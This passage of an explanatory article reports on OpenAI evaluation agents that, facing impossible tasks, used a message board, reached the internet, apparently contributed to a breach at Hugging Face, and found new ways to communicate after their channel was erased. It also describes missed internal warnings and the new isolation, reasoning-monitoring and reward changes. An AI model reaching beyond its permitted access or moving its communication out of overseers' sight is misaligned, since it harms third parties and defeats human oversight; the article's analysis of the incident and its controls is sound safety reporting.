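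The evidence therefore favours describing each run as a planner with a narrow goal and a mistaken picture of its overseer, and the training that produced it as an indifferent process. The company's handling of the warnings was largely an indifferent process too. An internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who led the response to a security problem in early July didn't know what this meant. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that on-call staff also saw an alert on 27 June and decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

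In early July, OpenAI treated the planners as an accident. Its security team closed a known hole and rebuilt the service that the agents had been misusing, which happened to erase their messages. Two days later, newly started agents had found other ways to communicate. These were separate runs, so the agents weren't continuing an old plan, but they had the same habits and the same kind of impossible task.

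To limit what its agents can do, OpenAI is now isolating them more strictly and monitoring their reasoning. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. To change what the agents aim for, it is rewarding models for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely, and training them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. Staff are also now expected to pause the activity when the most serious alerts come in, unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.
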